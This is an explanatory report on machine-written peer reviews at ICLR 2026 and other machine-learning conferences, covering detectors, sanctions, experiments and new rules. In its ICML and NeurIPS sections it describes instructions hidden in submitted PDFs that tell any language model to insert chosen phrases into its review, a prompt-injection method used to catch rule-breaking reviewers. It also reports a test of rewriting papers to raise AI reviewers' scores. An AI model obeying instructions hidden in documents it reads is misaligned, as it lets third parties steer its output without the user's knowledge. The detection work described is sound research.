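According to ICLR's *Town Hall* session page, the organising committee led an open discussion on subjects such as the review process, policy and the venue. The page has a video but no transcript or minutes. The next posts on ICLR's blog after the conference cover the rules and tools for 2027, not the town hall. A forum user wrote up the 2025 town hall, but no similar account of the one in Rio seems to have appeared. It is therefore unclear from the written record whether anyone asked the organisers about penalties for reviewers or the number of flagged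 reviews.

A week before the conference, ICLR (2026) published the abstract of an invited lecture by Percy Liang of Stanford University. The lecture was about Marin, a project that develops language models entirely in public. Anyone can propose, review or run an experiment through the software site GitHub. In the abstract, Liang presented this as an improvement on peer review.

Marin's approach would let reviewers find a flaw before the researchers had spent months on the work, whereas a conference reviewer sees only the finished paper. But it relies on volunteers to examine other people's experiments. A well-known project can attract them, while most of the 19,525 submissions probably could not.

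Some workshops dealt with related questions. The organisers of one on science after human-level AI asked whether people would remain central to discovery or become curators of what machines produce. At another, Bruno Menezes presented a system that answers scientific questions only when it can find supporting evidence in a collection of documents. Menezes regards declining to answer as a correct response that others can check. By contrast, the reviewers whom authors complained about in November had passed on a model's criticisms without checking them against the paper.

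Attendees from IMC and IIA-LNCC did not mention the dispute in their accounts of the conference. IMC's researchers found it easy to meet capable people, and the Brazilian researchers from IIA-LNCC valued the feedback on their work. Both organisations published these accounts on their own websites, where a complaint about reviewing would have been out of place. People at a conference are also more likely to have had a paper accepted, so those with the strongest grievances may not have attended.

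### A sound programme or a process in crisis

On 31 March, more than three weeks before the conference, the program chairs had judged that the programme reflected "ICLR's established standards" despite the growth in submissions and the unexpected events. Their main published evidence was that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was much the same as in earlier years. They also credited the area chairs, who had taken on an unusually large workload.

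Press coverage was much harsher, but most of it relied on the events of November. In December, Plagiarism Today described the conference as "beset by controversy", based on *Nature*'s report and the Pangram scan. Intelligibberish's *ICLR 2026 Opens in Rio Under a Cloud* (2026) used the estimate of machine-written reviews and the leak to argue that the vetting of AI research had basic weaknesses. Neither article offers independent evidence that ICLR accepted the wrong papers.

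Some outlets also misreported the scan's results. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa called the affair a scandal in *Скандал в света на ИИ* and reported that 61% of reviews showed signs of joint work by people and AI. In Pangram's results, 61% was the share of submitted papers that were mostly human-written. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* attributed the 21% estimate to the conference itself, making it sound like an official finding. Semafor also noted that the problem extends well beyond AI research, citing a publisher that retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles in 2023.

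*ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* had better evidence, because it drew on the published reviews and on cases in which they had harmed authors. It acknowledges that none of the problems was entirely new, but says the 2026 reviews had made long-standing worries "very concrete".

These criticisms can be correct even if the chairs were right about the programme. Suppose 10,000 of the submissions were good enough for ICLR. The organisers could have rejected nearly half of them because of careless reviews and still filled the conference with good papers, but thousands of authors would have had good reason to complain. The chairs were judging the papers that got in, so their verdict is weak evidence about how fairly ICLR treated the rest.

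*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay about ICML, makes a more sweeping criticism. It calls conference reviewing "impossibly bad" and describes the accepted papers as a random subset of the submissions. It mainly argues that organisers respond to problems by adding work for people, who then hand more of it to language models, and it concludes that only a dramatic dismantling of the system would help. The argument about added work could apply equally to ICLR, where the detector checks gave area chairs more work in a year when they already had too little time.

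Chance clearly played a large part in which papers were accepted, but selection was not random, at least at conferences before ChatGPT. In the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each committee had accepted a random 20% to 25% of the papers, they would have disagreed on 32% to 38%. A similar experiment at ICLR 2026 would have tested the chairs' verdict far better than the overall acceptance trend does, but their retrospective does not report one.

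## Stricter enforcement at ICML and NeurIPS in 2026

ICLR planned to punish reviewers for bad reviews, whether a person or a language model wrote them. In 2026, two other conferences punished people simply for using a language model where the rules forbade it. ICML used instructions hidden in the papers to catch reviewers, and one track of NeurIPS rejected papers based on Pangram's scores. Both published how many people or papers they penalised.

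### ICML's two policies

ICML had banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. In November of that year, its chairs surveyed past reviewers about what to do next. Only 74 of the 500 people they asked in the second survey replied. About 40% of them strongly preferred to review under a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred to use a model. About half would have insisted on a ban for reviews of their own papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that any single rule would alienate a large part of the community, so they wrote two rules.

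ICML's conservative policy barred reviewers from using a language model at any stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. Its permissive policy let them use one to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to summarize the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors. Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper, but those who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it. ICML assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed, and the chairs say that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned the conservative one.

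A reviewer caught under the ban had therefore agreed to it beforehand. The complete ban also made violations easier to prove, because the chairs only had to show that the reviewer had used a model. Agarwal and colleagues recognised that once a conference allows polishing, it can no longer rely on certain detectors.

### Phrases hidden in the papers

The chairs compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to each PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. Software then searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

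An innocent reviewer would be flagged only if their review contained both phrases by chance. If an ordinary review contains seven phrases from the 170,000-phrase dictionary, the chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is about (7 / 170,000)², or 1 in 590 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, the chance of even one false match is about 1 in 11,000, close to ICML's own figure of 1 in 10,000.

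This protection does not depend on how a reviewer writes, because the draw is random. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a detector based on style would repeatedly flag anyone who naturally wrote like a chatbot.

The search found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

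The first version of ICML's post attributed the 497 papers to 506 "reciprocal reviewers", authors nominated as reviewers through their submissions. The chairs corrected this on 26 March, explaining that they had caught 506 reviewers in total, but only 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The other 108 had no such paper for ICML to reject.

The method misses many people because it works only if the reviewer gives the model the PDF, the model follows the instruction, and the phrases remain in the submitted review. In the chairs' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But if a reviewer pastes only a draft review into a chatbot for polishing, the chatbot never receives the instruction. The method was also publicly known for almost the entire review period, and the chairs admitted that it might catch only the most careless users.

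An anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of how many users the hidden phrases missed. Of the 1,486 respondents, 732 said they had reviewed under the ban, and 22.5% of these admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had already caught. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban, so if 22.5% of those not caught had used a model, the hidden phrases caught fewer than one in five users. The fraction could be lower, since some people may not admit a violation even anonymously. Many of those missed had probably used a model only to polish their text or understand the paper, the two most common uses in the survey.

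In the summer of 2026, NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers it sent out for review, to enforce its ban on uploading submissions to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, then withdrew the objection after finding one in a second paper. Auer argues that hiding instructions treats reviewers as suspects and damages trust. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort and helped develop the method, replied that researchers had given it "overwhelming support".

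The Transmitter reports that the telltale phrases at NeurIPS include "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unprompted. ICML's calculation would apply to NeurIPS only if NeurIPS also drew its phrases at random from a large set, and the NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details.

### What ICML's experiment measured

ICML also used its two policies to run an experiment. Kim and colleagues, who include the conference's program chairs, randomly moved 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review those papers, while reviewers under either policy could review the rest.

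| | Moved to the ban | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length, about 7%, was more than trivial. Area chairs rated the reviews written under the permissive policy slightly higher, but about half of that difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

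They also took 1,920 reviewers who had no strong preference and randomly assigned each to one of the two policies. They could compare reviews from both groups on 940 papers. Scores differed by an average of 0.002 points, and reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% longer. This time area chairs rated both groups equally.

It would be easy to conclude that language models don't affect reviewers' scores. But Kim and colleagues randomised the rule, and many people broke it. If the rule affects scores only by changing who uses a model, then:

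difference between groups = effect of using a model × difference in the share of users

In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the ban reported using a model, a difference of 69 percentage points. In a sample of reviews by the randomised reviewers, Pangram labelled 65% of those written under the permissive policy and 52% of those written under the ban as at least partly AI-written, which suggests a much smaller difference of 13 points.

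The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from about −0.07 to 0.07. With the survey's figures, using a model could change a reviewer's score by at most about 0.1 points on average. With Pangram's, it could change the score by up to half a point in either direction, a large effect on a six-point scale. The experiment is good evidence that the choice between these two policies made little difference to decisions, but much weaker evidence about how using a model affects scores.

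Neither policy allowed a model to write the review, so the experiment did not compare human reviews with fully generated ones, the kind that caused the dispute at ICLR. However, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

### NeurIPS and the position papers

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of presenting new technical results. For 2026, its chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves, use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes, and declare how they had used it. On 2 June, NeurIPS announced that it was desk-rejecting 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and asking for evidence that another 123 complied with the rule.

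The chairs began with Pangram's usual settings, which divide a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words. Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of the submissions. The chairs found this surprisingly high, so they ran the detector on a control set of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, held before ChatGPT's release. It flagged fewer than half the passages in each of those papers.

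The chairs then switched to passages of about 100 words, so that a few AI-written sentences would cause less of the surrounding text to be flagged. This made the detector less sensitive. Ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write had all scored 100% under the usual settings, but only seven now scored 90% or more.

Finally, they took ten short passages from the 2022 papers and had a model edit, translate, rewrite or replace them. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden edits and none of the permitted ones. But ten passages is a very small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of permitted edits would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none in a test of ten.

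The chairs set these thresholds:

| Share of passages flagged | Further evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one above 80% | Rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejection unless the authors prove compliance | 123 |

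Authors in the last group had until 15 June to supply a version history that included a draft from before they used AI, and to show that the model had added no new substance. The others normally could not appeal. The chairs argued that the research community should not have to distinguish responsible from irresponsible heavy users. The policy authors had agreed to did not mention keeping drafts, and the chairs' argument is reasonable only for those who knew they would need them.

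Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram on old human reviews that a model had lightly polished. It labelled 3.1% of them as AI-generated. A 6,000-word position paper has about 60 passages of 100 words. If a model had polished the paper, Pangram would flag about two of them at that rate, far fewer than the 48 needed for a score of 80%, so Saha and colleagues say that their results need not contradict the rejections. But they warn that errors within a paper may not be independent, because an author whose style causes an error in one passage may cause errors in all of them.

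Jessica (2026) argues in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* that even if Pangram made no mistakes, it would flag both authors who let a model do their thinking and authors who have their own ideas and ask a model to write them up. If 40% of authors belong to the first group and 20% to the second, two-thirds of the flagged papers come from the first group. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one, rejection becomes worthwhile at exactly that share. If the second group grows to 25%, the share falls to 62% and the flag alone no longer justifies rejection.

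These percentages are guesses, as Jessica says. The NeurIPS rule prohibited both practices, and the objection is to the rule itself, which excludes some good papers along with the careless ones. Even so, Jessica considers the number of questionable AI-generated papers the bigger threat for now.

### What ICLR could have borrowed

| | ICLR reviews | ICML reviews | NeurIPS position papers |
|---|---|---|---|
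| Proof | An area chair finds the review poor | Both random phrases appear in the review | Pangram flags most of the paper, sometimes with other evidence |
| Who bears the errors | Authors whose bad reviews nobody reports | Very few innocent reviewers, but guilty reviewers' co-authors lose papers | Authors whom the detector wrongly flags |
| What it misses | Plausible generated reviews | Anyone who withholds the PDF or removes the phrases | AI-written papers that someone has reworded enough |
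| Human work | Judging every flagged review | Checking 795 matches and replacing deleted reviews | Testing the detector and reading appeals |

ICLR could not safely have used the NeurIPS method on its reviews. A typical review fits into one or two passages, so one misclassified passage can decide the result. If the 22,000 or more ICLR reviews with one of Pangram's "edited" labels were all lightly polished human drafts, an error rate of 3.1% would mean that Pangram had labelled about 700 other such drafts as fully AI-generated.

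ICML's hidden phrases would have suited ICLR better. They require relatively little human work, although *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* ridicules the hand-checking as a waste of labour. The chairs would have had to add the phrases to the PDFs before reviewing began in October 2025, so it was too late to use them by the time Pangram published its scan.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it on the review form, so the phrases alone would not have proved a violation. But if both phrases appeared in a review whose writer had declared no use, the chairs would have had almost conclusive evidence that the reviewer had broken the disclosure rule. Failing to disclose could already lead to a desk rejection.

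The same test flagged about 2.9% of the reviews written under ICML's permissive policy, which also let reviewers upload papers. At that rate, it would have flagged about 2,200 of ICLR's 76,139 reviews. That is far fewer than Pangram flagged, but they would probably have included many of the reviews that authors complained about most, because a reviewer who leaves a chatbot's opening words in a review is unlikely to remove two odd phrases further down.

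## Whether machine-written reviews do harm

The organisers of ICLR and ICML treated machine-written reviews as a problem, but people disagree about what the harm is. A model's review might get the wrong paper accepted, or it might simply be a bad review. A reviewer who uploads an unpublished paper to a chatbot might breach its authors' confidentiality. Authors who expect a fellow researcher's judgement may also feel cheated if a model made it instead, even if the review is excellent. These harms can occur separately. For example, a model running on the reviewer's own computer can write a useless review without leaking the paper.

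### Do models give higher scores?

Pangram found that ICLR 2026 reviews with more AI text tended to have higher scores. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares 9,000 AI-generated and 9,000 human-written reviews of papers about language models from the same conference. The AI-generated reviews had an average score of 4.43, and the human-written ones 4.13.

A gap of 0.3 points could arise even if language models had no effect on scores. Suppose half of all reviewers are lenient and give 5 on average, and the other half are strict and give 4. If half of the lenient reviewers have a model write their reviews but only a quarter of the strict ones do, the AI-generated reviews will average 4.67 and the others 4.40. The two groups of reviews may also cover different kinds of papers, because reviewers bid on the papers they want and those who use a model may bid differently.

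Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, made this comparison for ICLR 2024, using GPTZero's detector to estimate that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews were AI-assisted. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, made a similar comparison on 10,945 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each review a model had written, and counted anything above 15% as AI-assisted. They also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, review 540 ICLR 2025 papers by itself.

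| Source | Comparison | AI scores higher by |
|---|---|---|
| *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* | AI-generated and human reviews of different papers, 2026 | 0.30 |
| Russo Latona and colleagues | AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers, 2024 | 0.14 |
| Sharma and colleagues | AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers, 2024–25 | 0.24 |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4o alone and human reviews of the same papers, 2025 | 1.62 |

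The two figures from Sharma and colleagues are for papers with little or no AI text. Only the GPT-4o comparison rules out lenient reviewers as an explanation, because GPT-4o scored the papers without a human reviewer. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of how human reviewers rated it, so its scores were most inflated for the papers they rated lowest. AI-assisted reviews also scored weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but hardly differed from them on better papers.

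The AI-generated reviews of 2026 were much less generous than GPT-4o's. Some reviewers may have let a model write every word but chosen the score themselves, which would weaken Emi's argument that they had handed over their judgement. They may also have used stricter models. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers, each with a statement that its authors had used no AI. The most generous reviewer gave an average score of 8.43 and rated 99% of the papers weak accept or higher. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave an average of 3.95 and rated only 7% that highly. An author's score may therefore depend on which chatbot the reviewer uses, which would also explain why some authors complained of brutal AI reviews even though AI reviews were generous on average.

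AI-assisted reviews can also appear to favour AI-assisted papers when different papers are compared. In the data of Sharma and colleagues, scores from AI-assisted reviews were 0.25 points higher for papers written without AI and 0.63 points higher for papers written with it. Among reviews of the same paper, the difference between these two effects fell from 0.38 to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. The AI-assisted papers were more often weak, and AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers whether or not they were written with AI.

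### From scores to decisions

To test whether AI-assisted reviews affect acceptance, Russo Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had exactly one such review with a similar paper that had none. For example, they could match a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted 8 to one on a related topic with human scores of 6, 5 and 7. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if their other scores were borderline. The reported p-value for the overall effect implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.8 points, so the effect could be very small.

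Sharma and colleagues' model of ICLR decisions offers a rough check. In that model, each extra point in a paper's average score adds 3.33 to the log-odds of acceptance, so a change in one review has this effect:

change in log-odds = 3.33 × (change in the review's score / number of reviews)

ICLR 2024 papers had about 3.8 reviews each. Raising the score in one review by 0.14 points would raise the odds of acceptance by about 13%, close to the 13.8% that Russo Latona and colleagues measured. Raising one of four scores by the larger gap of 0.24 points would lift a paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 55%.

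About 8,000 of the papers that ICLR decided on in 2026 had both human and AI-generated reviews. If the 3.1-point increase in acceptance rate from 2024 applied to them, about 250 papers were accepted that would otherwise have been rejected, probably displacing a similar number of others. This extrapolation may be off because the 2024 figure covers assisted reviews as well as fully generated ones, and some area chairs in 2026 may have discounted the flagged reviews. ICML's experiment found almost no difference in acceptance between its two policies, but neither policy let a model write the review.

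It is harder to tell whether AI reviews make decisions worse. For ICLR 2024 and 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that 77.7% of human reviews agreed with the final decision, against 73.8% of AI-assisted ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a larger gap in ICLR 2026 data. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time.

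Part of the larger gap probably comes from averaging, because an average of more reviews is less noisy. If AI-generated reviews were distributed randomly among papers, these papers had about 2.5 other reviews each but only 1.4 generated ones. According to *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the reliability of ICLR 2025 scores was 0.33 for one reviewer and 0.66 for the average of about four, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement with the decision is also an imperfect test. Area chairs base decisions largely on human reviews, so a reviewer who is right when the others are wrong can count as wrong.

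Area chairs' use of models could matter more, because each paper has only one meta-review. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI text in up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews. Papers with such a meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers with similar scores and a human-written one. When GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews for 230 papers by itself, it would have accepted 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 47%, so the area chairs were evidently not just following the model's recommendations. They may have found it easier to use a model for papers they already meant to accept.

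### How good the reviews are

An area chair who replaced every AI-generated review with an ordinary human one could still miss serious mistakes, because human reviewers can miss them too. In an experiment at a leading machine-learning conference between 2022 and 2024, researchers put a major error into a central claim in each of three versions of a paper. Only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted error, according to Kim and colleagues. GPT-4, a model from 2023, consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another when prompted towards it, and missed the third, according to the slides of NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025).

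The best evidence that models can improve reviewing comes from ICLR itself. In a randomised trial at the 2025 conference, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read reviews and sent private suggestions to the reviewers. It looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Before sending anything, it checked that its feedback did more than praise the reviewer or repeat the comment. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews. Nitya Thakkar of Stanford University reported these results in the NeurIPS slides:

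- 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, about 17 percentage points more than among those who received none.
- The reviewers who made revisions adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions, by an automated count that agreed with human labels 92% of the time.
- Human evaluators preferred the revised reviews.
- Acceptance rates did not change significantly.

In this trial, people judged the papers and the model criticised their reviews. The reviewers whom authors complained about in November 2025 had apparently used a model to judge the papers, and had either checked its reviews themselves or not checked them at all.

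A model that reviews papers by itself should at least give the same paper the same score twice. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

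Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test, though Voss presents the result as a serious failure. If all papers were alike and the runs independent, a model that gave its usual score about 94% of the time would pass for only 56.5% of papers (0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.565). Depending on the model, the scores for 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point. Different human reviewers disagree far more, though none of these studies had the same person review a paper ten times. A model that gave every paper a 6 would also pass, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

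*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that simulated AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human ones, averaging 0.88 against 0.81 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in as many as 1% of the real ICLR reviews. Among the real reviews, those that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated were only slightly more alike than the rest.

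In the simulation, the AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The correlation between two human reviewers at ICLR 2025 was about 0.33. If people and models were judging the same underlying quality, the correlation between them should be about √(0.49 × 0.33), or 0.40. The models' agreement therefore seems to come partly from something that human reviewers value less. But the simulation used only 60 papers, and *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports somewhat better results for the models. On 300 ICLR 2026 papers, all three models tested gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. The human ratings also separated papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but none of the models' ratings did.

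In other studies, people or models judge the reviews directly. According to Times Higher Education, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared 134 human reviews from a paid service with reviews of the same papers by Claude Opus. An AI judge always preferred Claude's, and three former journal editors, who saw only ten pairs, preferred them 87% of the time. The political scientist Musgrave objects that the judges did not have the papers, so they could reward a review's form but not check its substance.

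A review's form can mislead judges. In another trial described in the NeurIPS slides, researchers padded reviews with useless text, such as a copy of the paper's abstract, and the average quality rating rose from 3.73 to 4.29 out of 7. AI judges may also have their own preferences. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), the AI judge rated reviews by GPT and Qwen well above human ones.

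In a study quoted by Costello (2026) in *Prompt from new AI reviewer paper*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours evaluating human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The AI reviewers were competitive even with the top-rated reviewers for *Nature* journals. But Costello explains that the study's prompt is meant for a coding agent with access to the paper and any data and code. Someone who just pastes a PDF into a chatbot will probably get a worse review.

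The reviewer's own effort matters too. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a reviewer describes using a model to check whether papers had compared their methods fairly with older ones, and catching problems that a tired reviewer would have skipped. The same reviewer then received a review with more than twenty objections, several of them false, and suspected that a model had written it. Gans, in *what to do about ai referee reports*, describes a typical case from journals, a report that listed proofs as missing when they were in the appendix. If models make careful reviewers better and careless ones worse, an average effect near zero can hide a lot of harm to individual authors.

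### Confidentiality

Whether a reviewer breaches confidentiality depends on the service and its settings, so no one can tell from the text of the review. ICML's hidden phrases could show that someone had uploaded a paper, but not whether the company running the service kept it or used it for training.

The possible damage from a leak also depends on the conference. ICLR makes its submissions public, and Pangram could download them within weeks of the reviewers finishing, so an upload in October exposed them only a little early. ICML and NeurIPS keep most rejected papers private, so a leak there could reveal work that its authors had not planned to publish for months. None of the studies above measured how often leaks happen, or whether a leaked idea ever reached a competitor. The risk is a good reason for conferences to name approved services or supply one themselves, but it is not an argument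 against AI reviews in general.

### Alex Imas and the case for sanctions

Alex Imas, the University of Chicago economist who helped audit AI detectors, argues that conferences have to decide whether they want human judgement. As Emi summarises the argument, if models are good enough to replace reviewers, conferences should run the models themselves and stop asking people. But if human judgement should remain part of the process, they must punish reviewers who submit fully AI-generated reviews.

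Imas doubts that conferences can simply tolerate such reviews, because of what economists call a pooling equilibrium. If an area chair can't tell a review that took four hours from one that took a minute with a chatbot, both reviewers get the same credit, and the careful one has little reason to keep doing the extra work. Within a few rounds, chatbot reviews replace the human ones. Checking quality doesn't solve this, according to Imas, because judging a review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper.

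The reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cost an average of 5.8 cents each. At that price, 76,139 reviews would have cost about $4,400. By Sharma and colleagues' measure, the share of ICLR reviews with substantial AI text almost doubled in a year, to 27% in 2025.

But many people still wrote their own reviews even when cheating was easy. At ICML, 77.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had not used a model. In a sample of reviews by people who had chosen the ban, Pangram labelled 59% as human-written. This suggests that a rule reviewers have agreed to can slow the crowding out, which supports Imas's call for sanctions more than the prediction of a collapse.

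Imas is only partly right about how much work checking takes. An area chair can quickly confirm that a reference is invented or that a claim about the paper is false. It takes a close reading to discover that a review missed a false step in the main proof, but human reviewers miss errors too, as the test with planted errors showed.

Imas's choice leaves open why human judgement should matter if a model's is as good. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that peer review is one way researchers collectively decide where their field should go, so handing that power to a few AI companies would need the community's consent, even if the models were accurate. It also argues that people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas copies of one model repeat the same mistake on thousands of papers. Despite the favourable results of the Harvard comparison, King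 also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science.

Researchers have not agreed on whether machine-written reviews do harm. In one survey, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. At ICML, 29.4% of main-track papers required reviewers who used no model. A conference that has led authors to expect human judgement owes it to them, and a secretly generated review breaks that promise however good it is, though a conference could openly promise something else.

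### Ben Recht and the case against policing

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, blames the conferences. In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, he recalls that computer science program committees used to be small groups who met in person and discussed every paper. They have since become bureaucracies that set rules for thousands of strangers. Recht argues that each new rule makes reviewing more mechanical, and that language models are well suited to mechanical work. He therefore sees machine-written reviews as a symptom of a process that had already stopped requiring much thought. He thinks policing them only adds more procedure, and he expects reviewers to respond by scanning PDFs for hidden instructions before uploading them.

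Human reviewing was unreliable before ChatGPT, and even a perfect ban on models would not change that. But policing does have some effect. In ICML's randomised experiment, reviewers under the ban used models less, and the hidden phrases caught at least some of the careless users.

Recht wants to tear down the conferences but offers little to replace them beyond the hope that a solution will emerge on its own. The old committees could not handle today's numbers, since ten minutes of discussion for each of ICLR's 19,525 submissions would take more than 400 eight-hour days. A commenter who had started in machine learning as a master's student in India said that people without famous employers or large computing budgets treat an acceptance as the highest honour available. They could lose the most if the conferences disappeared before anything else could give their work recognition.

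### Labelled AI reviews

Some venues now publish or test AI reviews openly. In July 2026, the journal TMLR began an experiment in which every submission receives one AI-generated review alongside the usual human ones. The AI review assesses only whether the evidence supports the claims. TMLR needs the help because submissions are arriving faster. According to Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, argues that journals themselves should govern AI reviewing, and that finding a good arrangement will take many experiments.

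Labelling an AI review removes the deception, and the journal can choose a service that protects confidentiality. An area chair can also give one labelled AI review its proper weight, whereas three secret ones look like three independent opinions. Restricting the review to soundness also makes sense, because human reviewers often miss errors and someone can check a specific claim that an equation is wrong. False alarms could still waste a lot of time. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites false positive rates of up to 35% for systems that look for errors in papers.

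The AI conference AAAI provided AI-generated reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 edition. In a large survey, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising new points. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and make technical errors. They saw the two kinds of review as complementary.

If conferences used official AI reviews, authors could tailor their papers to them. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* tested this by giving a model a paper and its AI review and asking it to rewrite the paper. The rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper, involved no new experiments, and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Most of the changes were to style, such as more words like "robust" and "consistent". If an official AI score counted towards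 acceptance, almost every author would have a reason to do this. Scores would also depend heavily on the choice of model, since the same papers averaged 3.95 with one model and 8.43 with another. A written list of possible errors, without a score, is much safer.

Labelling one AI review doesn't stop reviewers from secretly generating others. It might make cheating easier, because reviewers could reword the labelled review and submit it as their own. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, avoids this risk in its 2026 experiment by showing AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviews. The authors then rate the AI reviews for accuracy and relevance, and the AI reviews play no part in the decision.

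NeurIPS chose a more direct test for 2026, randomly assigning volunteer reviewers to work without a model, use one freely, or use one in a structured way. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. Unlike the judges in the Harvard comparison, the chairs will know the papers, but they may still overrate longer reviews.

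## The rules ICLR wrote for 2027 and the first signs of how they work

For ICLR 2027, reviewers may still get limited help from a language model, but they now have to show the organisers what they thought of the paper before the model rewrote their review. The conference did not add an official AI reviewer. The program chairs also limited how many papers each author could submit.

### What reviewers now have to hand in

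Under ICLR's policy for 2027, anyone who uses a language model to write or edit any part of a review or meta-review must disclose it. They must also fill in a text box with their original assessment of the paper, in their own words, and their exchanges with the model. Someone who polished a review over several rounds has to include what they typed in each one. Authors don't see any of this, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the review. The organisers suggest submitting the original text instead, because they are "much more interested in your unedited thoughts".

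Using AI to write the original assessment counts as misrepresentation, and so does a substantial mismatch between that assessment and the final review. Suppose a reviewer's original assessment says that the experiments use outdated comparisons and that a proof skips a step, but the final review lists those two objections and ten more. In 2026, this reviewer could have declared that a model had only helped with the wording, and disproving that would have been very hard. Under the 2027 rules, a senior area chair can compare the two texts and ask where the other ten objections came from.

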